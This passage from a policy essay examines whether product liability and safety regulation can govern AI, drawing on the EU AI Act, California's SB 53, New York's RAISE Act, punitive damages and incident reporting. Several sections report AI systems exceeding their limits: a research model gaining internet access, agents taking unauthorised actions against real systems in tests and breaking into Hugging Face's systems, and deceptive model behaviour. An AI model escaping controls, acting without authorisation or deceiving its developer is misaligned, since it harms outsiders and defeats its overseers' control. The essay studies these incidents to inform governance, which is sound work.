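The problem is greater for general-purpose models, because their developers are far removed from the places where others use them. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, use policing as an example. A police force can measure how often a face-matching tool is wrong. But it can ask a general model to draft an email, summarise a witness statement or sort reports about children at risk, and no single error rate covers all of these tasks. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of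 such models until there is better evidence.

Dobbe concludes that product safety standards "will never be sufficient", although he accepts that they can be part of the answer. The AI Act gives some attention to the setting in which a high-risk system is used, since the deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. But system safety works best when somebody is in charge, as in an airline, which can change its procedures and retrain its pilots. Nobody runs a country's public debate, so the method is less useful for a democracy than for a hospital or a police force.

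### Can a safety standard protect a right?

Many lawyers think that the AI Act's methods are badly suited to protecting fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) write in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the Act treats AI systems as if they were "elevators or children's toys". Product safety law allows some harm as long as the risk is low enough. The AI Act likewise lets a company sell a high-risk system whose remaining risk is "acceptable", which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". In European rights law, the usual test is whether somebody has violated a right, not whether the measurable harm has reached a certain level.

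The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 10,000 applicants deserve a job interview, and 1,000 of them are over 50. One version of a hiring system wrongly rejects 3 percent of each age group, or 300 people in total. A new version wrongly rejects 1 percent of the younger applicants (90 people) and 15 percent of the older ones (150 people), or 240 in total. The new version is safer if measured by the total number of mistakes, but it is probably much worse under discrimination law.

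Kaminski and Selbst also criticise how the Act is enforced. They see its reliance on self-assessment for systems such as hiring software as a sign that it puts safety ahead of rights. Some countries have given enforcement to existing product regulators, which may know little about rights. The Act also gives individuals few rights, so fewer disputes about it may reach the EU's highest court. Data protection law gives people a clearer route to court because it lets them sue over the use of their personal data.

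Industry is strongly represented in the private bodies that write the EU AI Act's technical standards. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that consumer groups lacked the resources to take part properly, and that leaving value-laden choices to private bodies might be unlawful. Almada and Petit argue in *The EU AI Act* (2025) that product safety and fundamental rights are different legal traditions, and that combining them can fail if legislators ignore the differences.

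The European Parliament tried to address some of these concerns by adding a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some private companies must work out whose rights the system could affect and how. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) describes the assessment as a compromise and calls the lack of an agreed method for it "the 'elephant in the room'".

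Others think the conflict between measuring risk and protecting rights is exaggerated. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that the two are "not at odds" and proposes starting by weighing a system's purpose against the potential harm to people's rights. This seems right, though incomplete. For example, a good standard for hiring software would require separate error rates for older and younger applicants, which would also help a rejected applicant in court.

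However, a rejected applicant is an identifiable victim, and discrimination law already gives her a claim. The rights assessment does less to address harms without an identifiable victim. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that the assessment does not cover every cloud contract, data centre investment or partnership between AI companies. A few companies could come to control the technology through such deals.

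### Suing on behalf of the public

Supporters of the product framing can reply that the law already has ways to protect the public when no individual can sue. For example, an attorney general can bring a suit, like those that eight states brought against OpenAI in October 2026. Such a suit needs no injured client, but the company must have broken a law, and it is not illegal to offer accurate news summaries that people prefer to a newspaper.

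Public nuisance comes closer to Smuha's idea of societal harm. It is an old legal claim against unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or river. It can work even when many companies contributed to the harm. Ten Californian cities and counties sued manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use in homes decades earlier. They did not have to prove which company's paint was in which house, and in 2019 three companies settled for $305 million.

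Other courts have refused to apply nuisance law to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of lawful products. In 2024 Ohio's highest court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over products, in a case where two counties had won $650 million from pharmacy chains.

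The Ohio ruling should worry supporters of the product framing because, in a state with a similar statute, classifying AI as a product could help injured users while removing one of the few claims suited to societal harm. A legislature could avoid this by stating in its AI bill that nuisance claims remain available.

Class actions deal well with one part of the problem, losses too small to justify individual lawsuits. If a pricing algorithm unlawfully overcharges ten million people by $3 each, nobody will sue alone, but a lawyer may well bring a class action for the combined $30 million. But this is collective harm, and each person in the class must still have been injured.

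The US Supreme Court applied that requirement strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* in 2021. A credit bureau's name-matching software had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could recover damages for this error in federal court, because the rest had not suffered a concrete enough harm. Residents who have lost good reporting on their council would have even less chance of recovering damages.

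EU law is more generous. Under a 2020 directive on representative actions, approved organisations can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without proving that any consumer lost money or that the company was careless. The directive also covers breaches of the AI Act, which partly makes up for the lack of individual rights that Kaminski and Selbst criticise. But the organisation must show that a company broke one of the listed EU laws and that this harmed, or could harm, consumers' collective interests. Complaints about work or democracy will often fall outside the directive.

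### Duties to reduce systemic risk

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with societal harm more directly. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create for elections, public debate, fundamental rights and health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Outside auditors check their compliance every year. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, without having to find a defective product or an injured user.

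Kommerskollegium doubts that these duties are specific enough to enforce. The Act does not say how much gradual damage to public debate is too much if all the content is legal. The Commission's first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned more specific duties, including those on misleading account labels and researchers' access to data. But in February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not done enough about the risks of addictive features such as infinite scrolling. The duties can therefore be used against lawful design choices, at least where there is evidence of harm to users' health. Damage to trust or public debate would be harder to show.

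The duties also apply to each service separately. In the town, each company could assess its own assistant and truthfully report that the assistant had played only a small part in the newspaper's closure. Leicht sees the same difficulty in judging products one at a time. It is also unclear whether the duties apply to all AI assistants, because a chatbot that writes its own answers is not obviously a platform or a search engine.

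### Harms that still have no remedy

The harms that remain mostly come from many companies each acting lawfully. They include the loss of local reporting, a slow decline in trust and the disappearance of an occupation. Concentration of power is another, unless a company has broken competition law, because being large is not illegal. Surveillance that works as its buyer intended also belongs in this group, if the law permits it. Residents might challenge a government's use of such a system under constitutional or human rights law, but making the product safer would not help them.

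Smuha looks to environmental law for ways to address these harms, because pollution also builds up from many sources and harms people who never dealt with the polluter. She proposes public impact assessments, an agency to monitor AI's effects on society, and a right for anyone to challenge certain public decisions about AI without proving a personal injury. For example, a council that wanted to use AI to decide welfare claims would have to publish an assessment and consider residents' comments, and any resident could go to court if it did not.

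These proposals are most convincing for governments' own use of AI, where there is a decision to challenge. They would do less about private assistants that people freely choose to use. Trust and the rule of law are also harder to measure than pollution, as Smuha acknowledges, though she suggests starting with existing indexes that compare countries' rule of law. Monitoring could at least warn a government that local reporting was disappearing in time to fund it.

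For other losses, a lawsuit may be the wrong remedy even in principle. If AI makes translation cheap and most translators lose their work, millions of customers gain, and there may be no wrongdoing. Governments usually deal with such losses through taxes, unemployment benefits and retraining.

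## Catastrophic risks and dangers that arise before any sale

If a terrorist used an AI model to make a virus that killed thousands of people, the victims' families could sue the developer, and some might prove that the model's safeguards were defective. But the developer could pay only a small part of the damages, and a company that knows this has less reason to prevent the disaster. Product law also does little when a model causes harm before anyone sells it, or when a developer thinks losing a race to its rivals would be worse than losing a lawsuit.

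### A company can lose only what it has

Steven Shavell analysed the first difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), showing that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause will take too few precautions and engage in too much dangerous activity.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a company's AI model causes $1 trillion in damage. A loss of that size is possible, since the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. The average damage is then $1 billion a year. A precaution that halved the chance would save society $500 million a year on average, so it would be worth taking at a cost of $300 million.

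The company is worth $100 billion, so if the disaster happened, it would go bankrupt and lose only that much. Its own average loss is therefore $100 million a year. Halving the chance of disaster would save it only $50 million of that, so it won't spend $300 million on the precaution.

Making liability strict does not help. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would spare victims from proving a defect, but the developer still could not pay more than it owns. In this example, the company would take the precaution only if it had at least $600 billion to lose. Google is worth more than that, but a rich company can put a risky project into a subsidiary that owns very little.

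Shavell found that negligence can work better than strict liability here, because a careful company owes nothing. If the precaution cost $80 million a year, the company would reject it under strict liability, because it would save only $50 million in liability. Under negligence, the company would take the precaution, because doing so would remove the whole $100 million. The $300 million precaution is too expensive for the company under either rule. Negligence also works only if courts can say what a careful developer would have done, and there is little agreement on that for catastrophic risks.

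The calculation also covers only money. Executives do not want to cause a pandemic, and they and their families would be exposed to it too. Developers therefore already have reasons to prevent a catastrophe, but the threat of damages adds much less to those reasons than it should.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company Megan Garcia sued, shows how quickly a defendant's wealth can shrink. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, it had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million.

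Lawsuits were only part of the cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing. The company told the court that high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators had left it short of cash. It spent about $7 million a month on computing in the first eight months of 2026, and its revenue had never passed $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

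The company had agreed earlier in the year to settle five of the families' cases, including Garcia's, so the best-known claims were no longer outstanding. It still faced claims from states and, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), other private lawsuits. Kentucky had sued in January for civil penalties and a court order, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described as the first case by a state over harm from a chatbot. Pennsylvania had sued under its law against posing as a licensed doctor. Several other states had investigated the company and tried to agree on safety terms with it, but the talks failed before the bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

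An auction in December produced two winning bids. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered more than $32 million for the app, including $24.7 million in cash, and Disney offered $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The proceeds must cover the costs of the bankruptcy and the existing debts, so anyone with a new claim may recover only part of it.

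The buyer will probably not have to make up the difference. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims. Someone the app hurt in 2025 would then usually have to seek payment from the proceeds of the sale. The states also worry that a buyer could drop the company's restrictions on children's chats, because those restrictions are voluntary.

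This is a real example of a defendant with little left to pay, but it doesn't show that the company neglected safety because it expected to go bankrupt. After the lawsuits began, the company blocked users under 18 from open-ended conversations, so liability may have had some effect. Garcia had also sued Google, which can afford to pay damages, though even Google might not be able to pay for a $1 trillion disaster.

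### Harm before there is a product

If a phone charger factory explodes before it has sold any chargers, the neighbours cannot claim under product liability law. They have to sue for negligence or under the law on dangerous activities, and a workplace inspector investigates the factory, not a consumer agency. Most countries have no equivalent inspector for AI laboratories.

Developers often use a new model inside the company for weeks or months before releasing it, and some models never go on sale. Internal deployment can be riskier than public release, because the model may have fewer restrictions and access to the company's own code and computers. The model could damage those systems, help a careless employee do something dangerous, or reach the outside world.

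In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

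No product law required any of this. There was no buyer to bring a product claim and nothing for a consumer agency to recall. Internal deployment is one of Leicht's main reasons for doubting that product regulation can deal with the most severe risks. Someone injured by an escaped model could still sue for negligence, but would first have to find out which laboratory it came from.

Models have already affected outsiders during tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people in ten test runs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also published accounts of such behaviour in July 2026. A safety check just before a sale would come too late to prevent incidents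 like these.

### When being late costs more than being sued

Leicht's other concern is that a developer in an economic or geopolitical race may break the rules and accept the consequences, even if it is rich enough to pay for all the harm it causes.

A hypothetical company can release a model now or test it for another three months. The tests would reduce the expected damage from $5 billion to $1 billion, saving the company $4 billion in liability. But a rival is about to release a similar model, and coming second would cost the company $10 billion in profit, so it will release its model now.

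Skipping the tests is the wrong choice for society. Most of the $10 billion would go to the rival, so it is not a loss to society as a whole. If customers lost only $1 billion by waiting three months for the model, the tests would leave society $3 billion better off. Higher damages could change the company's mind, but they would have to exceed the harm it caused. A rule that made both companies run the tests would work better, because neither would fall behind.

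Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point to past races in meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation, in which companies cut corners on safety because other people bore the costs of accidents. The races ended once regulation shifted those costs to the companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars, where they think safety helped determine which companies succeeded. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader, while Uber, which had a poor safety record, sold its self-driving unit. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its permit to run driverless cars in California in 2023, and later closed its robotaxi business.

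A few companies are not much evidence, but the Cruise case shows that a regulator can impose heavy losses on a reckless company. The regulator took Cruise's cars off the road, which hurt the company much faster than a lawsuit could have. No American product agency has a similar power over a general AI model, and a permit to operate on public roads would not have covered laboratory experiments.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see little reason for countries to neglect safety in a race with each other, because the country that adopts a dangerous system suffers most of the accidents. They compare this with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. Their argument is plausible for a faulty hospital system, but less so for an agent that breaks into computers abroad or a model that helps someone make an infectious virus.

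### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes an accident that could have been far worse. Some disasters would cost more than any company could pay, and these damages would make companies pay for risking one while they still have money.

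The company in the judgment-proof example creates $1 billion of expected damage a year, but can expect to pay only $100 million. The other $900 million falls on everyone else. Suppose the company also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a near miss, in which a model escapes its controls and does modest damage before somebody stops it. If a court awarded $9 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, the company's expected payments would rise by $900 million a year, to match the expected damage.

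If the $300 million precaution halved the chance of near misses as well as catastrophes, it would now save the company $450 million in punitive damages and $50 million in ordinary damages. The total of $500 million equals what the precaution saves society, so the company would take the precaution.

A smaller company might not be able to pay $9 billion, so Weil would make developers buy liability insurance. The insurer would charge a careless company more, so carelessness would cost the company money every year and not only after an accident. The insurer would also have a strong reason to inspect the laboratory and insist on precautions.

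One difficulty with the proposal is that many near misses hurt nobody. OpenAI's model gained internet access in September, but unless it injured someone or damaged something, there would be no claimant and no punitive damages. Outsiders may never hear of such an incident. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found no duty to report near misses in California's or the EU's incident rules, and they found none in the other jurisdictions they studied.

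American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* in 2003, the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages. After a near miss that caused $10 million in damage, the limit would be around $90 million, one hundredth of what the example requires. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, who would include most of those at risk from a catastrophe. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, a requirement Weil would drop. A legislature could charge the company through a tax or civil penalty instead, but this would no longer be a lawsuit over a product.

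Insurance would have limits too. California and New York do not generally allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so legislators there would have to change the law. Insurers also have little data on AI accidents. Nuclear power offers a precedent. The Price-Anderson Act has required American reactor operators to buy insurance since 1957 and to share the cost of larger accidents. But their combined cover is only about $16 billion, less than 2 percent of the damage in the example.

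Perhaps the greatest difficulty is that the award depends on the yearly chance of catastrophe, which a jury would have no reliable way to estimate. If that chance is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award falls from $9 billion to $90 million. The company might also learn to prevent the kind of near miss that leads to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely.

### How speculative is the risk?

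Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players work out the odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophes have no comparable record or precise model, so forecasts are personal judgments that can differ by orders of magnitude.

They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user, by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. An asteroid posed a speculative risk in this sense in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

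Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that nobody gives important decisions to an untested system. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they let it run anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deceptive behaviour, but see this as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model for signs of deception, and better protection for power grids and other infrastructure would help against misaligned AI as well as criminals.

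The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument, which assumes that developers can discover bad behaviour in settings where little can go wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems and those in the British tests affected outsiders before anyone had trusted them with important work. Misaligned behaviour with real effects is therefore no longer speculative, though a catastrophe caused by it still is, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because people noticed these incidents and none came close to mass casualties.

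Narayanan and Kapoor expected policymakers to face this kind of uncertainty, which is why they prefer resilience. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes it harder to build a biological weapon whether or not the attacker uses AI. Such measures do not depend on a forecast, and they protect people from models that no government controls. But they work best against dangers that somebody has anticipated, and they do little to make developers more careful.

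People who expect a catastrophe also want the transparency duties, incident reporting and whistleblower protection that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears.

### The case for regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest basing duties on the kind of company building AI rather than on a particular product or model. The duties would cover companies that spend a very large amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year.

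Supporters of regulating AI companies rather than individual models give two main reasons. First, many laws identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, but this measure goes out of date as developers find other ways to improve a model, such as giving it longer to work on each answer. Second, many of the dangers concern the company as a whole, including how well it protects its models from theft and what it lets them do internally. Bank supervisors similarly check whether the whole bank is sound, not just its individual loans.

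A spending threshold would spare startups and most businesses that use AI, but it would also miss a small company that cheaply copied a leading model or removed the safeguards from an open one. This gap may be acceptable if the most dangerous abilities appear first at the largest companies, because governments would then have some time to prepare. Leicht also prefers regulating companies to regulating products.

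Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They say a rule for a general model has to ignore the differences between its uses, so it ends up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would regulate uses and impacts, including safeguards outside the AI system.

Their argument is convincing for discrimination in hiring, where the harm depends on the use. It is weaker for a model that is stolen or escapes during a test, because there is not yet any use to regulate. Wang and colleagues also write about rules for models, and they share Ball and Ramakrishnan's doubts about computing power as a measure of danger. A duty to guard against theft does not require anyone to predict what customers will do.

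### What developers must do before release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident, of certain kinds, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks and of how far outsiders took part in it.

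SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of models. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from this use, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. But a loss of control generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A developer might not have to report that a model briefly gained internet access if nobody was hurt.

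SB 53 does not let the state block a release, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A penalty of that size would not persuade the company in the earlier example to spend $300 million on a precaution. The law relies on publicity instead. A company that has published a plan will find it harder to abandon quietly, and a court might later use the plan to judge whether the company was careful.

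New York's RAISE Act will apply similar rules from January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the state will set up an office to oversee them. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

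The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

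These duties still depend on the European market. They can cover the development of a model the company intends to sell there, but probably not a model that stays inside an American laboratory. They are also unusual. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI rules in 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger American rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers of the most capable models would have to assess the risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

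| | Before release | Inside the laboratory | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and a report on the model | Regular summaries of risks from internal use | None |
| RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan and information about the model | Plan must address internal use | None |
| EU AI Act | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Covers development of models meant for the EU market | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
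| Amodei's proposal | Risk assessment and outside testing | Resident evaluators and a waiting period | The government could block risky training |

Of these, Amodei's proposal deals most directly with racing and internal deployment. The waiting period would start before anyone had sold the new model, and it would apply to every American developer, so a company that observed it would not fall behind its domestic rivals. But an agency would need enough experts to judge which training is risky. Amodei also runs one of the companies that could best afford to comply. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The proposal could help Anthropic and still be good policy, but Amodei's stake in it gives legislators a reason to check whether each duty would keep out smaller competitors without making anyone safer.

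### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

The American government already looks at some models before their release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement.

Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed rumours of such an order in their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They considered voluntary tests a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare for a model's new abilities. A month is long enough to fix some of the software flaws a new model can find. Narayanan and Kapoor worried much more about licences, and asked supporters of tighter controls to explain what limit they would set.

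On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A company may be free to refuse the tests, but it will hesitate to refuse if it thinks officials can take its model off the market anyway.

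The withdrawal shows that the government can act against a model much faster than a court or the CPSC normally could, and without waiting for an injury. That speed would be valuable if a model turned out to be dangerous. But export law exists to control what reaches foreigners, not to decide whether a model is safe, and it would not help with a model the developer kept inside an American laboratory.

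New medicines and airliners also need approval, but their manufacturers can read the requirements in advance and challenge a refusal. AI developers and the public know much less about what the government expects of a model. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Congress could replace these arrangements with a law that set out the tests, the grounds for stopping a model and a right of appeal. Such a law would still do little to control open models from abroad.

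## Which parts of product regulation can be adapted to advanced AI

Legislators can adopt some tools of product regulation without the rest. A tool suits advanced AI if it does not depend on an injured buyer, takes effect before harm occurs, and can be enforced by a court or agency today. No tool clearly meets all three conditions, but several come close.

| Tool | Works without an injured buyer? | Acts before the harm? | Enforceable against AI companies today? |
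|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes | Sometimes, if one report prevents the next incident | Partly, in California and the EU |
| Independent testing | Yes | Yes | Rarely, because most of it is voluntary |
| Recall | Yes | Only if someone spots the danger early | In the EU, but no American agency has a clear power over chatbots |
| Approval before sale | Yes | Yes, but not before internal use | Only for some uses, such as medical devices |
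| Warnings | Partly | Only if people heed them | Partly, through lawsuits |
| Duties after sale | Partly | Sometimes | Partly, through lawsuits |
| Shifting the burden of proof | Not in a damages claim | Only through deterrence | From 9 December, in EU countries with the new liability law |
| Damages for defects | No | Only through deterrence | Yes, but courts have decided few AI cases |

Damages do badly on the first two tests, yet nothing else in the table pays the victims. The other tools can only supplement them.

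### Reporting dangers before anyone gets hurt

Since 1974, American companies have had to report a dangerous product within 24 hours. When the CPSC (1974) announced the deadline, a spokesman called the new duties "unprecedented in the history of consumer protection". The 24 hours begin when a company has information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial risk of injury, even if there has been no accident. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. The CPSC currently advises companies, "when in doubt, report", and many reports turn out to need no further action.

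The new state laws on frontier models in most cases require developers to report an incident only after it has caused harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require actual harm: a loss of control that kills or injures someone, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, can occur before anyone is harmed. If spies copied the weights of a leading model, its developer would not have to report the theft under either law unless harm followed.

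Europe is stricter about the theft of model weights. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives five days as the deadline for reporting a serious security breach, including stolen weights. Serious harm to mental health also counts, so a psychotic episode that a chatbot helped cause could be reportable in Europe but not in California. These reports go to the EU's AI Office, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, but it will apply to little until the postponed high-risk rules take effect.

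| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US product safety law | A defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, among others | 24 hours | CPSC | Usually nothing, unless there is a settlement, a legal complaint, an official safety finding or the company's consent |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
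| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in New York's financial regulator, or a suitable authority in an emergency | An anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | National market surveillance authorities | No general duty to publish |
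| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident, including stolen weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office | No general duty to publish |

The most valuable part of the American product rule is its trigger, a duty to report anything that could create a substantial risk. Such a duty would cover the event in September 2026 when OpenAI's research model gained limited internet access. The event did not have to hurt anyone to reveal a weakness that other laboratories might share.

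Developers could fairly object that models misbehave constantly in tests designed to make them misbehave, and that reporting every case would overwhelm the regulator. The CPSC avoids much of this problem because its reporting duty concerns products already in commerce. A similar duty for AI could cover only behaviour that reaches real people or outside systems, or that defeats a control the developer was relying on. That would include the unauthorised actions the UK AI Security Institute recorded, but not a model that lies in a role-playing exercise.

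The agency that receives reports also needs some power to act on them. The CPSC can seek a recall after a report. California's emergency office can review a report and pass it on, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop the model. Secrecy is a weakness of all five systems, though some of it is justified, because a detailed report could show criminals how to defeat a safeguard. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a searchable database of suspected side effects, which lets outside researchers look for patterns. A public database of AI incidents could leave out technical details and still let researchers look for patterns.

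Congress could create a single reporting system without overriding the states. Both state laws let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead if the state agency has designated that rule as at least roughly equivalent.

### How private laboratories gained their power

Independent testing of electrical goods in America began with insurers. After the engineer William Henry Merrill inspected electrical installations at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, insurers helped him open a laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. Insurers paid for fire damage, so they had reason to want honest tests.

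Federal law still does not require UL's mark on most household appliances, but many shops won't stock uncertified ones, and local electrical codes often call for certified equipment. This system can work quickly. After the hoverboard fires of 2015, Amazon demanded proof of safety from sellers, UL produced a standard for the boards' electrical systems, and by February 2016 the CPSC was telling companies to meet it.

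App stores, cloud companies and large business customers could play the retailers' part by refusing AI models that no outsider has tested. Insurers could also demand tests, but some now offer business policies that exclude harm from generative AI instead. Testing is also harder for AI than it was for UL. A laboratory can overheat a charger and see whether it burns, but testers disagree about what would prove a general-purpose model safe.

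### Certificates in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different reward to create demand for testing. A government commission would license several private certifiers. A developer could choose one, meet its safety and security standards, and undergo an annual audit. In return, people harmed when someone else misused the developer's models could not sue it in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence and product liability.

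If a fraudster used a certified company's model to empty a pensioner's bank account, she could sue the fraudster, but she could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the model escaped from a test and emptied her account by itself, she could still sue the developer. The developer would also have no protection from claims under consumer protection or civil rights law.

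Ball's main argument is that general-purpose AI resembles the telephone network, and nobody expects a phone company to compensate the victims of fraudulent calls. The comparison is imperfect because AI can help a fraudster write his script, which a phone company does not do. Ball also thinks a single bad ruling by an inexpert court could set the American industry back by months.

One risk is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's answer is that all of a certifier's clients would lose their protection if the commission revoked their certifier's licence, so each company would have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But if one certifier covered most of the leading developers, the commission might hesitate to punish them all at once.

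A deeper problem is that the certifier would have less to lose than UL's insurers did. It would depend on developers for business, and the harm from a bad certificate would fall largely on victims who had lost their right to sue. The definition of misuse would also matter a great deal. OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's death on his misuse of ChatGPT, and a certified company could make the same argument to claim protection from a lawsuit by a family like his.

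Ball offers weaker versions of the liability protection for certified developers. The full protection could apply only when damage is below a threshold, such as $500 million, or certification could create a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care. The presumption seems better for the public, because a victim with strong evidence could still win and the developer would have a reason to do more than the certifier asked. Ball warns that some companies might then decline to join.

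### Evaluators inside the laboratory

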